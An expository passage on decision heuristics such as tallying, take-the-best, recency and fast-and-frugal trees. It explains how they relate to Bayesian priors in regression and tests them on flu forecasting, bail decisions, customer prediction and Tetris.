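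A designer who controls the formula can shrink the weight on a starting value, but nobody sets the weight that a language model gives to a number in its prompt. One practical option is to keep the number out by asking the model for an estimate before showing it anyone else's figure. Another is to test for the number's influence. With search results, a developer can run the agent a second time with the results in reverse order and treat the question as unsettled if the answer changes.

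## Tallying and take-the-best as priors in regression

A program that compares options on several cues needs a weight for each cue. A designer can use a prior to pull those weights toward the ones a heuristic would use, much as an anchor pulls a single estimate toward a preset value. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love showed that certain regression models turn into tallying or take-the-best as their priors become infinitely strong. With no prior, the same models are ordinary regression or close to it. A designer can also choose a strength in between, which may predict better than either extreme.

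### The two rules on five comparisons

If a cue made R right predictions and W wrong ones in the training data, its validity is

v = R / (R + W).

Parpart and colleagues illustrate this with five comparisons on three cues. In the table, +1 means that a cue favours option A, −1 that it favours option B, and 0 that it favours neither.

| Comparison | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
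| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | B |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | B |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | A |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | A |

Cue 1 is right in three of its four predictions, so its validity is 3/4. Cue 2 is right in four of five (4/5), and cue 3 in one of three (1/3). A cue with a validity below 1/2 is wrong more often than right, so a program that learns cue directions from the data will reverse cue 3, which raises its validity to 2/3.

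Suppose a new pair has the cue values (+1, −1, −1). Take-the-best uses cue 2, the most valid cue, and chooses B. Tallying counts cue 1 and the reversed cue 3 for A and only cue 2 for B, so it chooses A. Without the reversal, tallying would also choose B.

Neither rule accounts for overlap between cues. If two cues nearly always agree, the second adds little information, but tallying still counts it in full. Linear regression accounts for overlap by finding the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the outcomes, coded +1 for A and −1 for B. Here the weights are 0.40, 0.37 and −0.34, and the new pair scores 0.40 − 0.37 + 0.34 = 0.37, which favours A.

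Those weights are very sensitive to the data, which causes variance that simple rules avoid. If B had been the better option in comparison 3, cue 2 would have matched every outcome, so the regression weights would have been 0, 1 and 0, and regression would have chosen B for the new pair. Tallying would still have chosen A, and take-the-best would still have chosen B.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is a standard way to make the weights less sensitive. It minimises

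sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights,

where θ sets the strength of the penalty. With θ = 0 it is ordinary regression. With θ = 5 the weights in the example shrink to 0.18, 0.25 and −0.12. This is the same shrinkage as in the bakery example, with zero as the preset value for every weight.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. If the curve has standard deviation η and the noise in the outcomes has variance σ², then θ = σ²/η², so a narrower curve, which is a stronger prior, gives a larger θ.

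An extremely strong ridge penalty does not produce tallying, which requires weights of equal size. When θ is very large, each weight is approximately (R − W)/θ, so the weights in the example approach zero in the ratio 2 : 3 : −1.

### How known signs lead to tallying

Parpart and colleagues derive tallying by adding the assumption that the designer knows each cue's direction in advance. A higher league position, for instance, should not make a football team more likely to lose. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the same assumption in early work on tallying. The prior for each weight is then half a bell curve, with the wrong side of zero cut off. The proof that this "half-ridge" model becomes tallying has four steps.

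1. Before the cut, the model's belief about each weight after training is still a bell curve. When η is very small, its centre is approximately η²(R − W)/σ² and its standard deviation is approximately η.
2. Halving η divides the centre by four but the standard deviation only by two. As η approaches zero, the centre therefore becomes negligible compared with the width of the curve.
3. Cutting off the wrong side of zero then leaves almost exactly half a bell curve. Its average is η√(2/π), or about 0.8η, whatever the cue's record in training.
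4. All the weights now have the same size and differ only in sign. Their common size doesn't affect which option gets the higher total, so the model is simply counting cues.

With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and the directions inferred from the five comparisons, the weights are 0.00805, 0.00809 and −0.00802. Their magnitudes differ by less than 1 per cent, although the validities differ considerably.

In the proof, the direction of every cue's effect is certain, but the effects are so small compared with the noise that the training data can't show which is largest. The cues don't have to be equally important, because their weights are drawn from half a bell curve and can differ widely. These assumptions describe a problem with a few noisy records and well-understood cues fairly well, and one with thousands of clean records very badly.

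The result doesn't depend on the prior's bell shape. When the signs of the weights are known, Parpart and colleagues also reached tallying from the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares. They had some reason to expect take-the-best, because the lasso tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

### Take-the-best and overlapping cues

Parpart and colleagues built another model, COR, to reach take-the-best. Its prior suppresses information about how the cues vary together. COR runs one regression for each cue, all predicting the same outcomes. Each regression includes every cue, but the prior pulls all the weights toward zero except the weight of the cue that regression is for.

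With no prior, all these regressions are identical to ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, each one uses only its own cue, and the weight is

(R − W) / (R + W) = 2v − 1.

In the example these weights are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.33, so the most valid cue has the largest weight. The model then finds the prediction furthest from zero and chooses the option that prediction favours. With an infinitely strong prior, that prediction always comes from the most valid cue that differs between the options, which is the cue take-the-best uses. If the model instead counts how many predictions favour each option, it becomes tallying.

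For the new pair (+1, −1, −1), the predictions change as follows.

| Penalty on other cues | Regression for cue 1 | Regression for cue 2 | Regression for cue 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | A |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.36 | 0.31 | A |
| 10 | 0.43 | −0.46 | 0.31 | B |
| Infinite | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.33 | B |

This connection is looser than the one for tallying. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that COR is misspecified, because it treats a single outcome as if it were several. The prior also produces only the weights, and the rule of following the most extreme prediction is added separately. The proof therefore shows that a penalty can reproduce take-the-best, but not that someone with strong and coherent beliefs would use it.

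*Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) instead assumes that take-the-best generates the outcomes, apart from random errors. The model learns the order of the cues, the direction of each and the error rate. Three cues allow 3! × 2³ = 48 combinations of order and direction, which the model treats as equally likely at first. Of these, 13 get four of the five comparisons right and none gets all five. Eight of the 13 choose B for the new pair and five choose A. Classic take-the-best uses one combination, while the probabilistic version averages over all 48, giving more weight to those that fit the comparisons better.

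On four real datasets, this version matched or beat classic take-the-best, and on three of them it also beat logistic regression, the usual form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. On the fourth, about cars' mileage, logistic regression did better except with the smallest training set. Peltola and colleagues also let the model ignore small differences in a numerical cue, which improved accuracy considerably on the mileage data but slightly reduced it on two other datasets.

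### Tests on 20 datasets

Parpart and colleagues tested their two models on 20 datasets that Gigerenzer and others used in 1999 to compare heuristics with regression. The tasks included predicting which of two houses sold for more and which of two mammals sleeps longer. Each dataset had 3 to 18 cues. They formed every possible pair of items in each dataset, trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 random pairs and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Two datasets had too few pairs for the largest training set.

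The half-ridge model was most accurate at an intermediate strength in all 20 datasets, whatever the number of training pairs. Tallying did worse than the version with no penalty, which is regression with the cues' signs fixed in advance. This result suggests that much of ordinary regression's trouble with small samples comes from giving cues the wrong sign. The researchers took the signs from the full dataset, including the test pairs, so every version had information that a real forecaster might lack.

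COR had to learn the directions from the training pairs, and the heuristics then did much better. With 10 or 20 training pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 datasets and take-the-best beat it in 18. Intermediate strengths again did best. Parpart and colleagues say this held for all 20 datasets, though in their appendix they say only that the peak was "usually" in the middle for the take-the-best version.

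In a separate test on the house prices, take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression after 20 training pairs but worse after 100. The data covered 22 houses, which make 231 pairs, and ten cues such as living space and the number of bedrooms. Regression overtook take-the-best even though this dataset suits take-the-best unusually well. The most valid cue was right in every pair where it favoured one house, and the next was right 99 per cent of the time.

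In these tests, the same house could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. When the researchers kept the training items out of the test, accuracy fell by a few percentage points, with the largest drop for the models with weak priors. The heuristics still beat regression in as many datasets as before.

All the methods also used simplified cues. Following the 1999 study, the researchers recorded only whether each value was above or below the median, so a house with slightly more than the median living space counted the same as a mansion. Regression can normally use the actual measurements and might have done better with them. The tests are a fair comparison of ways to combine yes-or-no cues, but they are weaker evidence about regression as people usually practise it.

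### Shrinking toward a heuristic instead of zero

Ridge regression pulls every weight toward zero, which is an odd starting assumption when the designer chose the cues because they seemed relevant. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, point out that nobody would expect the builders' experience to have no effect on the quality of a new house. They replaced zero with the weights of a heuristic, so that the program minimises

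‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖².

Here y holds the outcomes, X the cue values, w the weights to estimate and w_prior the heuristic's weights. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of squares.

The method first fits the heuristic to the training data. For tallying, it learns each cue's direction and then finds the single weight size, shared by all cues, that best fits the outcomes. In the five comparisons, the resulting weights are 0.375, 0.375 and −0.375. The method then fits the full regression with a penalty for moving away from those weights.

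| θ | Weights pulled toward zero | Weights pulled toward tallying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.37, −0.34 | 0.40, 0.37, −0.34 |
| 5 | 0.18, 0.25, −0.12 | 0.39, 0.37, −0.36 |
| Infinite | 0, 0, 0 | 0.375, 0.375, −0.375 |

Take-the-best uses weights that double in size with each step up in cue validity. In the example, they are 2, 4 and −1 times a common size, so each cue outweighs all the less valid ones combined.

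Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues first applied the method to the same 20 datasets, using a form suited to yes-or-no outcomes. They used 50 training pairs and 1,000 splits. The models with heuristic priors stayed reasonably accurate at every penalty strength, because even an infinite penalty leaves a working heuristic. Ridge regression's accuracy fell to about chance at very high penalties.

That fall is probably due more to rounding than to the prior. As shown above, a heavy ridge penalty makes the weights tiny but keeps them roughly proportional to R − W. Tiny weights can still pick the better option if the computer stores and compares them precisely enough. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention limited precision as one problem with very small weights, and concede that ridge regression may not often use such extreme penalties in practice. The worst-case comparison therefore overstates the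 value of the heuristic priors to someone who chooses a sensible penalty.

The researchers also checked whether any nonzero prior would work. They took the weights from ordinary regression, shuffled them among the cues and used them as the prior. This prior was not robust, so the prior has to contain roughly the right information about each cue. In another check, they fitted the prior on one part of the training data and the final weights on another. Unshuffled regression weights then made a worse prior than the heuristics on most of the datasets, and they were also more variable.

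The second application classified breast tumours as malignant or benign from nine features of cell samples, with 100 of the 478 cases used for training. The task was to judge one case at a time instead of comparing two. The heuristic priors were again the most robust across penalty strengths.

The third used simulated brain scans to estimate the brain's response to each of a series of pictures. When the pictures come only a few seconds apart, the responses overlap, and the standard method of estimating them all together gives unstable estimates. A simpler method runs a separate regression for each picture and lumps all the others together. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used its estimates as the prior for the standard method. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of nine combinations of timing and signal strength, and in all nine an intermediate penalty gave smaller errors than either method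 alone. Neuroscientists had developed the simpler method for technical reasons, so this result supports using a simple model as a prior for a complex one, whether or not the simple model resembles human thinking.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that both steps of their method use the same data, which could bias the results and make the model overconfident. In the five comparisons, for example, the program learns from the data that cue 3 points backwards, builds this into the prior, and then counts the same data as fresh evidence for it. The previous section's condition for a helpful anchor assumed that the designer chose the anchor without looking at the data, which isn't true here. The researchers found that their main results held up when they split the training data, which is reassuring about accuracy, and they suggest a fully Bayesian version to remedy the overconfidence.

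### Whether anyone could have chosen the best strength

Parpart and colleagues tried 21 prior strengths for the half-ridge model, from almost zero to almost infinite, and measured the accuracy of each on the test pairs. Accuracy peaked between the two extremes, but a forecaster who has only the training pairs couldn't use test accuracy to find the best strength. Tallying and take-the-best have no strength to choose, so comparing them with the best of many settings gives the regression models an advantage.

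The usual way to choose the prior's strength is to hold back some of the training data and see which setting predicts it best. This is feasible with 115 pairs, since each pair changes the measured accuracy by less than one percentage point. With ten pairs, each one changes it by ten points, so many strengths will appear equally good or differ only by luck. The method is therefore least reliable in small samples, where the prior matters most. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognise the same difficulty in choosing between tallying and take-the-best as the prior, although their results suggest that the choice may not matter much.

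A designer may be able to set the prior's strength using data from a similar problem. Parpart and colleagues found in their tests that the best strength for a dataset was roughly the same with 10, 20 and 115 training pairs. Theory predicts this for a correct prior, which describes the environment and shouldn't depend on how much of it the program has observed. A company that forecasts house prices in many towns could therefore find a good strength in towns with many recorded sales and use it in towns with few. A designer facing an entirely new kind of problem has no similar data to use, and Parpart and colleagues accept that the best strength may vary between domains.

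Pulling weights toward a heuristic has its clearest advantage when the penalty might be far too strong, because shrinking the weights to take-the-best is safer than shrinking them to zero. A more demanding test would be to choose the penalty's strength from the training pairs alone and then check whether the resulting model still beats the plain heuristic. The main results of both papers don't include this test.

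### Whether ignoring information helps in itself

Parpart and colleagues see their results as evidence against Gigerenzer and Brighton's strong claim about less-is-more effects, that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" even if information and computation were free. Parpart and colleagues argue that giving uncertain information less weight is better than ignoring it.

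Gigerenzer and Brighton had strong evidence that heuristics can beat serious competitors. Averaged over the 20 datasets, tallying and take-the-best both predicted new cases better than regression, although regression fitted the training data best. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods looked up 7.7. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked audiences to predict take-the-best's accuracy, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed 5 to 10 percentage points below regression.

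Take-the-best also did well against more flexible methods, including a neural network, at judging which of two cities is larger. When Brighton tested the methods only on cities not used for training, take-the-best was more accurate than all the others at every sample size. Earlier researchers had found that the more flexible methods overtook it as the training sample grew, but they had tested on all the cities, including those used for training, which rewards memorising.

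Their most direct evidence comes from comparing take-the-best with a version that differs only in accounting for overlap between cues. This version recalculates each cue's validity after every step, using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. It fits the training data better than take-the-best, but its accuracy on new cities is lower, at the level of the complex methods.

However, the more careful version predicted better in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best had no bias. In both cases, nearly all of the difference came from variance. Someone who ignores overlap is therefore assuming that the data are too scarce or noisy to measure it well, as is someone who uses a strong prior.

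The two sides agree about much of this, and Gigerenzer and Brighton even cite ridge regression as an example of a biased method that beats unbiased ones. But the two sides draw different conclusions. Comparing the two versions of take-the-best shows that one way of using extra information made predictions worse, not that every way would. An intermediate version that gave the overlap a little weight might have beaten both.

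Parpart and colleagues are right on the theoretical point. If an agent has a correct prior and unlimited computation, free information can't be expected to make its decisions worse, because it can always give that information no weight. But this guarantee depends on the prior being correct, and in practice nobody knows the exact prior. Parpart and colleagues also vary in how strongly they state their claim, writing that discarding information is "never" optimal in the abstract but "rarely, if ever" in the discussion. The evidence best supports the modest conclusion that ignoring information helps by reducing variance, and that giving it less weight usually works better if the designer can find a suitable weight. With ten examples and no experience of similar problems, the heuristic may still be the better choice.

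### A derivation from active inference

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) claims to reconcile the two sides by deriving take-the-best from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Looking at a cue lowers this quantity because the agent learns something about the options. Bogdan also assumes that the agent is unsure how reliable its evidence is. Each cue changes the agent's view of that reliability, and the theory counts this change as a penalty.

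When the agent is fairly sure of its reliability, the benefit of each cue outweighs the drawback, so the agent uses them all. When it is very unsure, the drawback eventually outweighs the benefit, and it is best to stop early. In Bogdan's calculations with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from 30 cues to five as this uncertainty increased. The best order is from most to least valid, provided that more valid cues do not tend to be less precise.

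Take-the-best decides on one cue, but Bogdan proves that stopping after five cues always leads to the same choice under certain conditions. The agent must start with no preference between the options and examine at least one cue. The cues must be independent of one another given which option is better, and every cue must favour one option or the other. The evidence from each cue, measured as log(v/(1 − v)) for a cue of validity v, must exceed the combined evidence from all the less valid cues.

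Validities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55 meet this last condition. The first cue counts for 2.94 and the other three add up to 1.71, so they cannot overturn it. Three cues with validities of 0.70 each do not meet the condition. If the first favours A and the others favour B, take-the-best chooses A, but an agent that adds up all three chooses B. The five comparisons at the start of this section also fail the condition, since cue 2 counts for 1.39 while cue 1 and the reversed cue 3 add up to 1.79.

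This proof does not use the uncertainty about reliability. If the first cue outweighs all the others, an agent that uses every cue makes the same choice as one that stops after the first. Gigerenzer and Brighton had already listed this condition, which comes from work published in 2006. Bogdan's new result is about when to stop. In the simpler model with yes-or-no cues, the agent stopped after exactly one cue in only 40 of the 1,875 combinations of settings, and used either no cues or all of them in the rest.

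Bogdan also used seven language models to test the broader idea of stopping early. Telling the models to reason at greater length lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions with no settled answer, where a correct response meant recognising that the question was unsettled. There was no such loss on control questions with definite answers. This is some evidence that long reasoning can do harm, but the experiment didn't involve ranking cues by validity, so it doesn't test the link with take-the-best.

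The derivation doesn't settle the dispute about accuracy either. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility instead of minimising expected free energy. The agent stops early because, under the theory, revising its view of its own reliability carries a penalty, and someone who only wants to pick the better option has no reason to count that penalty.

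## Simple rules used in place of learned models

A heuristic can also be the whole algorithm, without a regression model. Such a rule is easy to check by hand, but more data will not make it more accurate.

### Predicting that this week will be like last week

The recency heuristic predicts that the next value in a series will equal the latest one. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested it against Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes each week's official share on the following Friday. The heuristic predicts that the current week's share will equal the latest published figure.

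Google's engineers had picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a weighted sum. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, and over the next year its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. Correlation can overstate accuracy because it ignores constant errors. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. When swine flu struck in the spring of 2009, the model underestimated it for months because it had learned to predict flu in winter. The engineers expanded the model to about 160 variables, and it then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more revisions, Google closed the service in 2015.

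The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the true figure, from March 2007 to August 2015.

| Method | Using final CDC figures | Using first-published CDC figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 9% | 13% |
| Regression on last week's figure | About the same as recency | 12% |
| Google Flu Trends | 20% | 20% |

People usually quote the first column, but the second is closer to what a forecaster would have experienced, because the CDC revises its figures after publishing them and only the first version exists on the Friday. The second column leaves out some summer and autumn weeks for which no first version was available.

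The regression had two parameters, which the researchers updated every week, and it did as well as the heuristic. So the heuristic's success came mainly from using last week's official figure, and much less from leaving out fitted parameters. Google's original model did not use that figure, so the comparison was between two sources of information as well as between a simple method and a complex one. It also matters which old figure a forecaster repeats. Repeating the figure from a year earlier gave an average error of 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for recency and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

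### What recency gains and loses

The journal published four commentaries on the study. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, describe a mathematical result from one of them, by Jennifer Castle. If the average of a series shifts without the forecaster noticing, recency gives an unbiased forecast for the next period, while the model that was optimal before the shift gives a biased one.

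A made-up series shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose values hover around 2, each week's value keeps on average half of the previous week's distance from 2, and the weekly noise has a variance of 0.09. The best forecast goes halfway from last week's value back to 2, and its expected squared error is 0.09. Recency, which repeats last week's value, has an expected squared error of 0.12, a third higher. If the series then settles around 4, the old model's forecasts are too low by 1 on average, and its expected squared error rises to 1.09, while recency's returns to 0.12. Recency therefore adds a small error when the series is stable but avoids a large one after a shift. A regression refitted often on recent data offers similar protection.

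Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested forecasts that follow the latest trend:

forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before).

With a = 0 this rule is recency, and with a = 1 it predicts that the latest change will repeat in full. The average error stayed between 8.7 and 10.4 per cent for all values of a from 0 to 1, tested in steps of 0.01, so the trend hardly matters for a forecast one week ahead.

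The trend matters more for longer forecasts. If flu is rising by 0.3 percentage points a week, recency is off by 0.3 points after one week and by 1.2 after four. Gigerenzer describes a 2021 study by Aiken and colleagues that compared recency with a neural network, two linear models and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. None of them beat recency one or two weeks ahead, but the neural network did best at three to four weeks. A later study covered February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 disrupted the usual spread of flu. Simple exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent weeks more weight, did best in that study, and no other model consistently beat recency.

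Moss, in *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, objects that one week is too little time to prepare a response to an outbreak. Officials may also want to compare what happens if most people wear face masks with what happens if they don't, and recency gives the same forecast for both. Moss still accepts recency as a baseline that a complex model ought to beat, which is probably its best use in public health.

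### Whether the searches were useless

Search data may still have value despite Google's failure. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014), Preis and Moat compared two models of weekly flu levels from January 2010 to September 2013. One used only past flu figures, and the other also used the current week's estimate from Google Flu Trends. They refitted both models every week on a sliding window of recent data and tested them on the following week.

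| Weeks of data in the window | Reduction in average error from adding Google's estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 16 | 21.3% |
| 32 | 16.0% |

The largest reduction is partly due to a weak baseline, because a model fitted to only four weeks of flu figures has very little data. Its median error was 0.137 percentage points, compared with 0.095 for the same kind of model fitted to 16 weeks. The reductions of 16 and 21 per cent are a better guide. Preis and Moat did not test plain recency, so their results don't show by how much the combined model would have beaten it.

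Google Flu Trends made most of its overestimates during this period, yet its estimates still helped. A model refitted every week can correct for an input that is too high, as long as it stays too high by a similar amount. Google could probably have avoided much of its embarrassment by combining the search data with the CDC's latest figure.

### Recency in predicting customers

Retailers use a recency rule called the hiatus heuristic to decide which past customers are still active. It predicts that a customer will buy again only if they have bought something within a set number of months. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm put the limit at nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report a 2008 test that compared this rule with a standard statistical model of repeat buying fitted to half of the data. The rule misclassified 23 per cent of the airline's customers, and the model misclassified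 27 per cent. For the clothing firm, the figures were 17 and 25 per cent. The two methods tied for an online CD shop.

The rule has also been tested against random forests and logistic regression, which are stronger methods than that fairly old model. It predicted more accurately than both in 60 datasets on events that may or may not recur, such as purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks. Gigerenzer reports that it tied with them in 27 retail businesses. A shop that already knows its managers' limit can use the rule without training a model.

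### Rounding the weights

When several cues matter, a designer can fit their weights by regression and then simplify them. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called select, regress and round. It produces a checklist that a judge or doctor can add up mentally.

1. Select. Starting with no features, the program repeatedly adds the one that most improves the model, until it has k of them.
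2. Regress. It fits a logistic regression to those features, with a lasso penalty to restrain the weights.
3. Round. It rescales the weights so that the largest has size M, then rounds each to the nearest whole number:

weight = round(M × coefficient / size of the largest coefficient).

Suppose M is 3 and the regression gives coefficients of 1.20, 0.70 and −0.10. Rescaling turns them into 3, 1.75 and −0.25, and rounding makes them 3, 2 and 0, so the third feature drops out.

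Jung and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets, using problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve, which excluded image recognition, for example. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 scored 87 per cent on average, about the same as logistic regression with every feature. Random forests scored 92 per cent. The simple rules therefore put 13 pairs in 100 in the wrong order and the random forests only 8, a substantial difference when mistakes have serious consequences.

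Rounding the weights changed the score by less than one percentage point, so it does not explain the shortfall. Unlike a weighted sum, rounded or not, a random forest can learn that a feature matters only in combination with another. Choosing the whole numbers more carefully did not help. Jung and colleagues gave SLIM, a program that searches for the best possible whole-number weights, up to six hours for each model. It classified 86 per cent of cases correctly, the same as their own method, which takes almost no time.

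Gigerenzer presents this method as applied psychology, citing experiments in which people recalled rounded numbers better than exact ones. Jung and colleagues trace it instead to decades of research on linear models with crude weights, and to the checklists that practitioners already make. In their tests, rounding made the rules easier to use with almost no loss of accuracy, which supports a more modest claim than Gigerenzer's that rounding gives up precision "to improve prediction". Rounding may help more when a model is used in a new setting. Gigerenzer reports that equal weights matched ridge and lasso regression in predicting cancer patients' survival when researchers trained the models on one population and applied them to another.

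### The bail rule

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home until trial or must post bail. Many defendants can't afford bail and wait in jail. Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 non-violent cases that a large city's prosecutors handled between 2010 and 2015. The only legally relevant question there was whether the defendant would come back to court.

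Their method first produced a rule with five features, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. Unstable housing may well predict missed court dates, but counting it would send more poor people to jail. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only the defendant's age and the number of court dates they had missed, so the "select" step relied partly on human judgment.

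| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases defendants with fewer than 3.5 points and sets bail for the rest. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date gets 2 points for age and 2 for the missed date, for a total of 4, so the rule sets bail. A 35-year-old with the same record gets only 1 point for age, for a total of 3, and is released. Of the defendants with 3 points whom judges had released, about 20 per cent failed to appear.

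The judges released 69 per cent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 per cent of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 79 per cent, with 13.0 per cent missing court, and would require bail for about a third fewer people. The rule did almost exactly as well as random forests that used all 64 recorded features, and about as well as a lasso regression.

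These are estimates because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the actual outcome where the rule's decision matched the judge's, and a prediction from a separate statistical model where it didn't. These predictions could make the rule look too good if judges jail people for reasons missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each judge's cases. The estimated share of missed court dates stayed at about 12 to 14 per cent, even for judges whose decisions had matched the rule's nearly 80 per cent of the time, so that most of the outcomes used were real. This is reassuring, but a trial in working courts would be better evidence.

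The judges were not a very strong benchmark. Some released over 90 per cent of defendants and others only half, so part of the improvement came from treating like cases alike, which any fixed rule would do. The tie with the random forests is more impressive because it suggests that the other 62 features added almost nothing to the prediction of who would miss court.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. One answer to each question leads straight to a decision and the other leads to the next question, except at the last question, where both answers lead to a decision. Unlike take-the-best, which compares two options, a tree usually classifies one case at a time.

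The bail rule can be rewritten as such a tree:

1. Has the defendant missed a court date before? If not, release.
2. Is the defendant under 31? If so, set bail.
3. Has the defendant missed two or more court dates? If not, release.
4. Is the defendant under 51? If so, set bail. If not, release.

The tree gives the same decision as the points for all 12 combinations of age and record, so its estimated results are also the same: 79 per cent of defendants released and 13.0 per cent missing court. It requires no arithmetic, and only one question for a defendant with a clean record. It also makes the policy easier to criticise, since anyone can see that two people who have each missed one court date are treated differently because one is 30 and the other 31.

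Researchers working with economists at the Bank of England developed a decision tree for spotting vulnerable banks. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, it was competitive with logistic regression, the usual tool of financial economists, at predicting which banks failed in the 2008 crisis. One crisis is a small test, and some methods are harder to match than logistic regression. But a regulator has to justify its decisions to the banks it supervises, so similar accuracy may be enough reason to choose the tree, which is easier to explain.

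Courts seem to use short decision trees already. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton found that simple trees with few cues could accurately model British bail decisions. *Man and machine* (2026) adds that a two-factor rule best fit 75.5 per cent of the participants, and that Dhami found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. This research compared the trees with the participants' own decisions, so a good fit shows that a tree copies those decisions well, but not that they were based on good cues.

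People can learn to use better decision trees. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also cites a 2020 study in which military officers trained in fast-and-frugal heuristics made decisions as accurately as those trained in more complex methods.

### When a simple rule must agree with a weighted sum

Sometimes a simple rule is certain to make the same choice as a full linear model. When the model scores options with a weighted sum of cues, coded so that a higher value is always better, any of the following conditions guarantees the same choice.

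In simple dominance, one option is at least as good as another on every cue and better on at least one. The dominant option scores higher with any positive weights, so a program needs only to be told whether high or low values of each cue are better.

Cumulative dominance also requires knowing the order of the weights, but not their sizes. The program adds up each option's cue values, starting with the most heavily weighted cue. One option dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once.

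Weights are noncompensatory if each is larger than all the smaller ones combined, like the doubling weights that reproduce take-the-best.

| Condition | Option A | Option B | Why A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | A is never worse and is once better |
| Cumulative dominance | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | Running totals are 1, 1, 2 against 0, 1, 2 |
| Noncompensatory weights of 4, 2 and 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 4 is more than 2 + 1 |

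In the last row, the result depends on the weights. If they were 3, 2 and 2, B would win by 4 to 3.

Gigerenzer reports that Özgür Şimşek, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, found these conditions to be prevalent in a large and varied collection of real machine-learning datasets. Some of this is expected when there are few cues. If three unrelated yes-or-no cues are each true of half the options, one option simply dominates the other in 59 per cent of random pairs. With ten such cues, the figure drops to 11 per cent. But real cues are often related, which makes dominance more common. A house with more bedrooms, for example, usually has more living space too.

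Where the conditions hold, a heuristic has no more bias than the linear model and less variance. It can still perform worse than other models, since the linear model may itself be a poor one. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, random forests would have outperformed even a rule that perfectly matched logistic regression.

### Tetris

Şimşek found the same conditions in Tetris, in which a player fits falling pieces together to complete rows. The game has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ states, far too many for a program to examine. Programs commonly score each placement of a piece on a few features, such as how many gaps it would bury and how high the pile would become. They have to learn how much each feature matters.

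Suppose one placement buries no gaps and leaves the pile five rows high, while another buries one gap and leaves it six rows high. The first is better on both features (simple dominance), so a program can discard the second before it has learned any weights. If a third placement buries one gap but leaves the pile four rows high, neither it nor the first is better on both features. A designer who knows that a buried gap is worse than an extra row can still rule out the third by cumulative dominance.

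According to Gigerenzer, using the heuristic to remove the easy decisions greatly reduces the search and makes faster and more effective learning algorithms possible. The heuristic does not replace the learner, which works on the decisions that remain. The designer has to be right about the directions and order of the features, because a program that discards a good placement at the start never learns its value.

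### A household assistant built partly from heuristics

Simple rules can also work as parts of a larger system. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, August 2026) describes a simulated household assistant that has to interpret vague requests, such as "switch it on" in a room with a lamp, a television and a microwave.

The assistant first uses logical rules to remove impossible choices, such as an object that can't be switched on. It then scores each remaining object on how well it fits the previous action, how recently and often it has come up in the current session, and how well it fits the user's habits. A weighted sum of these three scores gives the object's total. If the best object leads the runner-up by less than 25 per cent, the assistant can ask the user what they meant.

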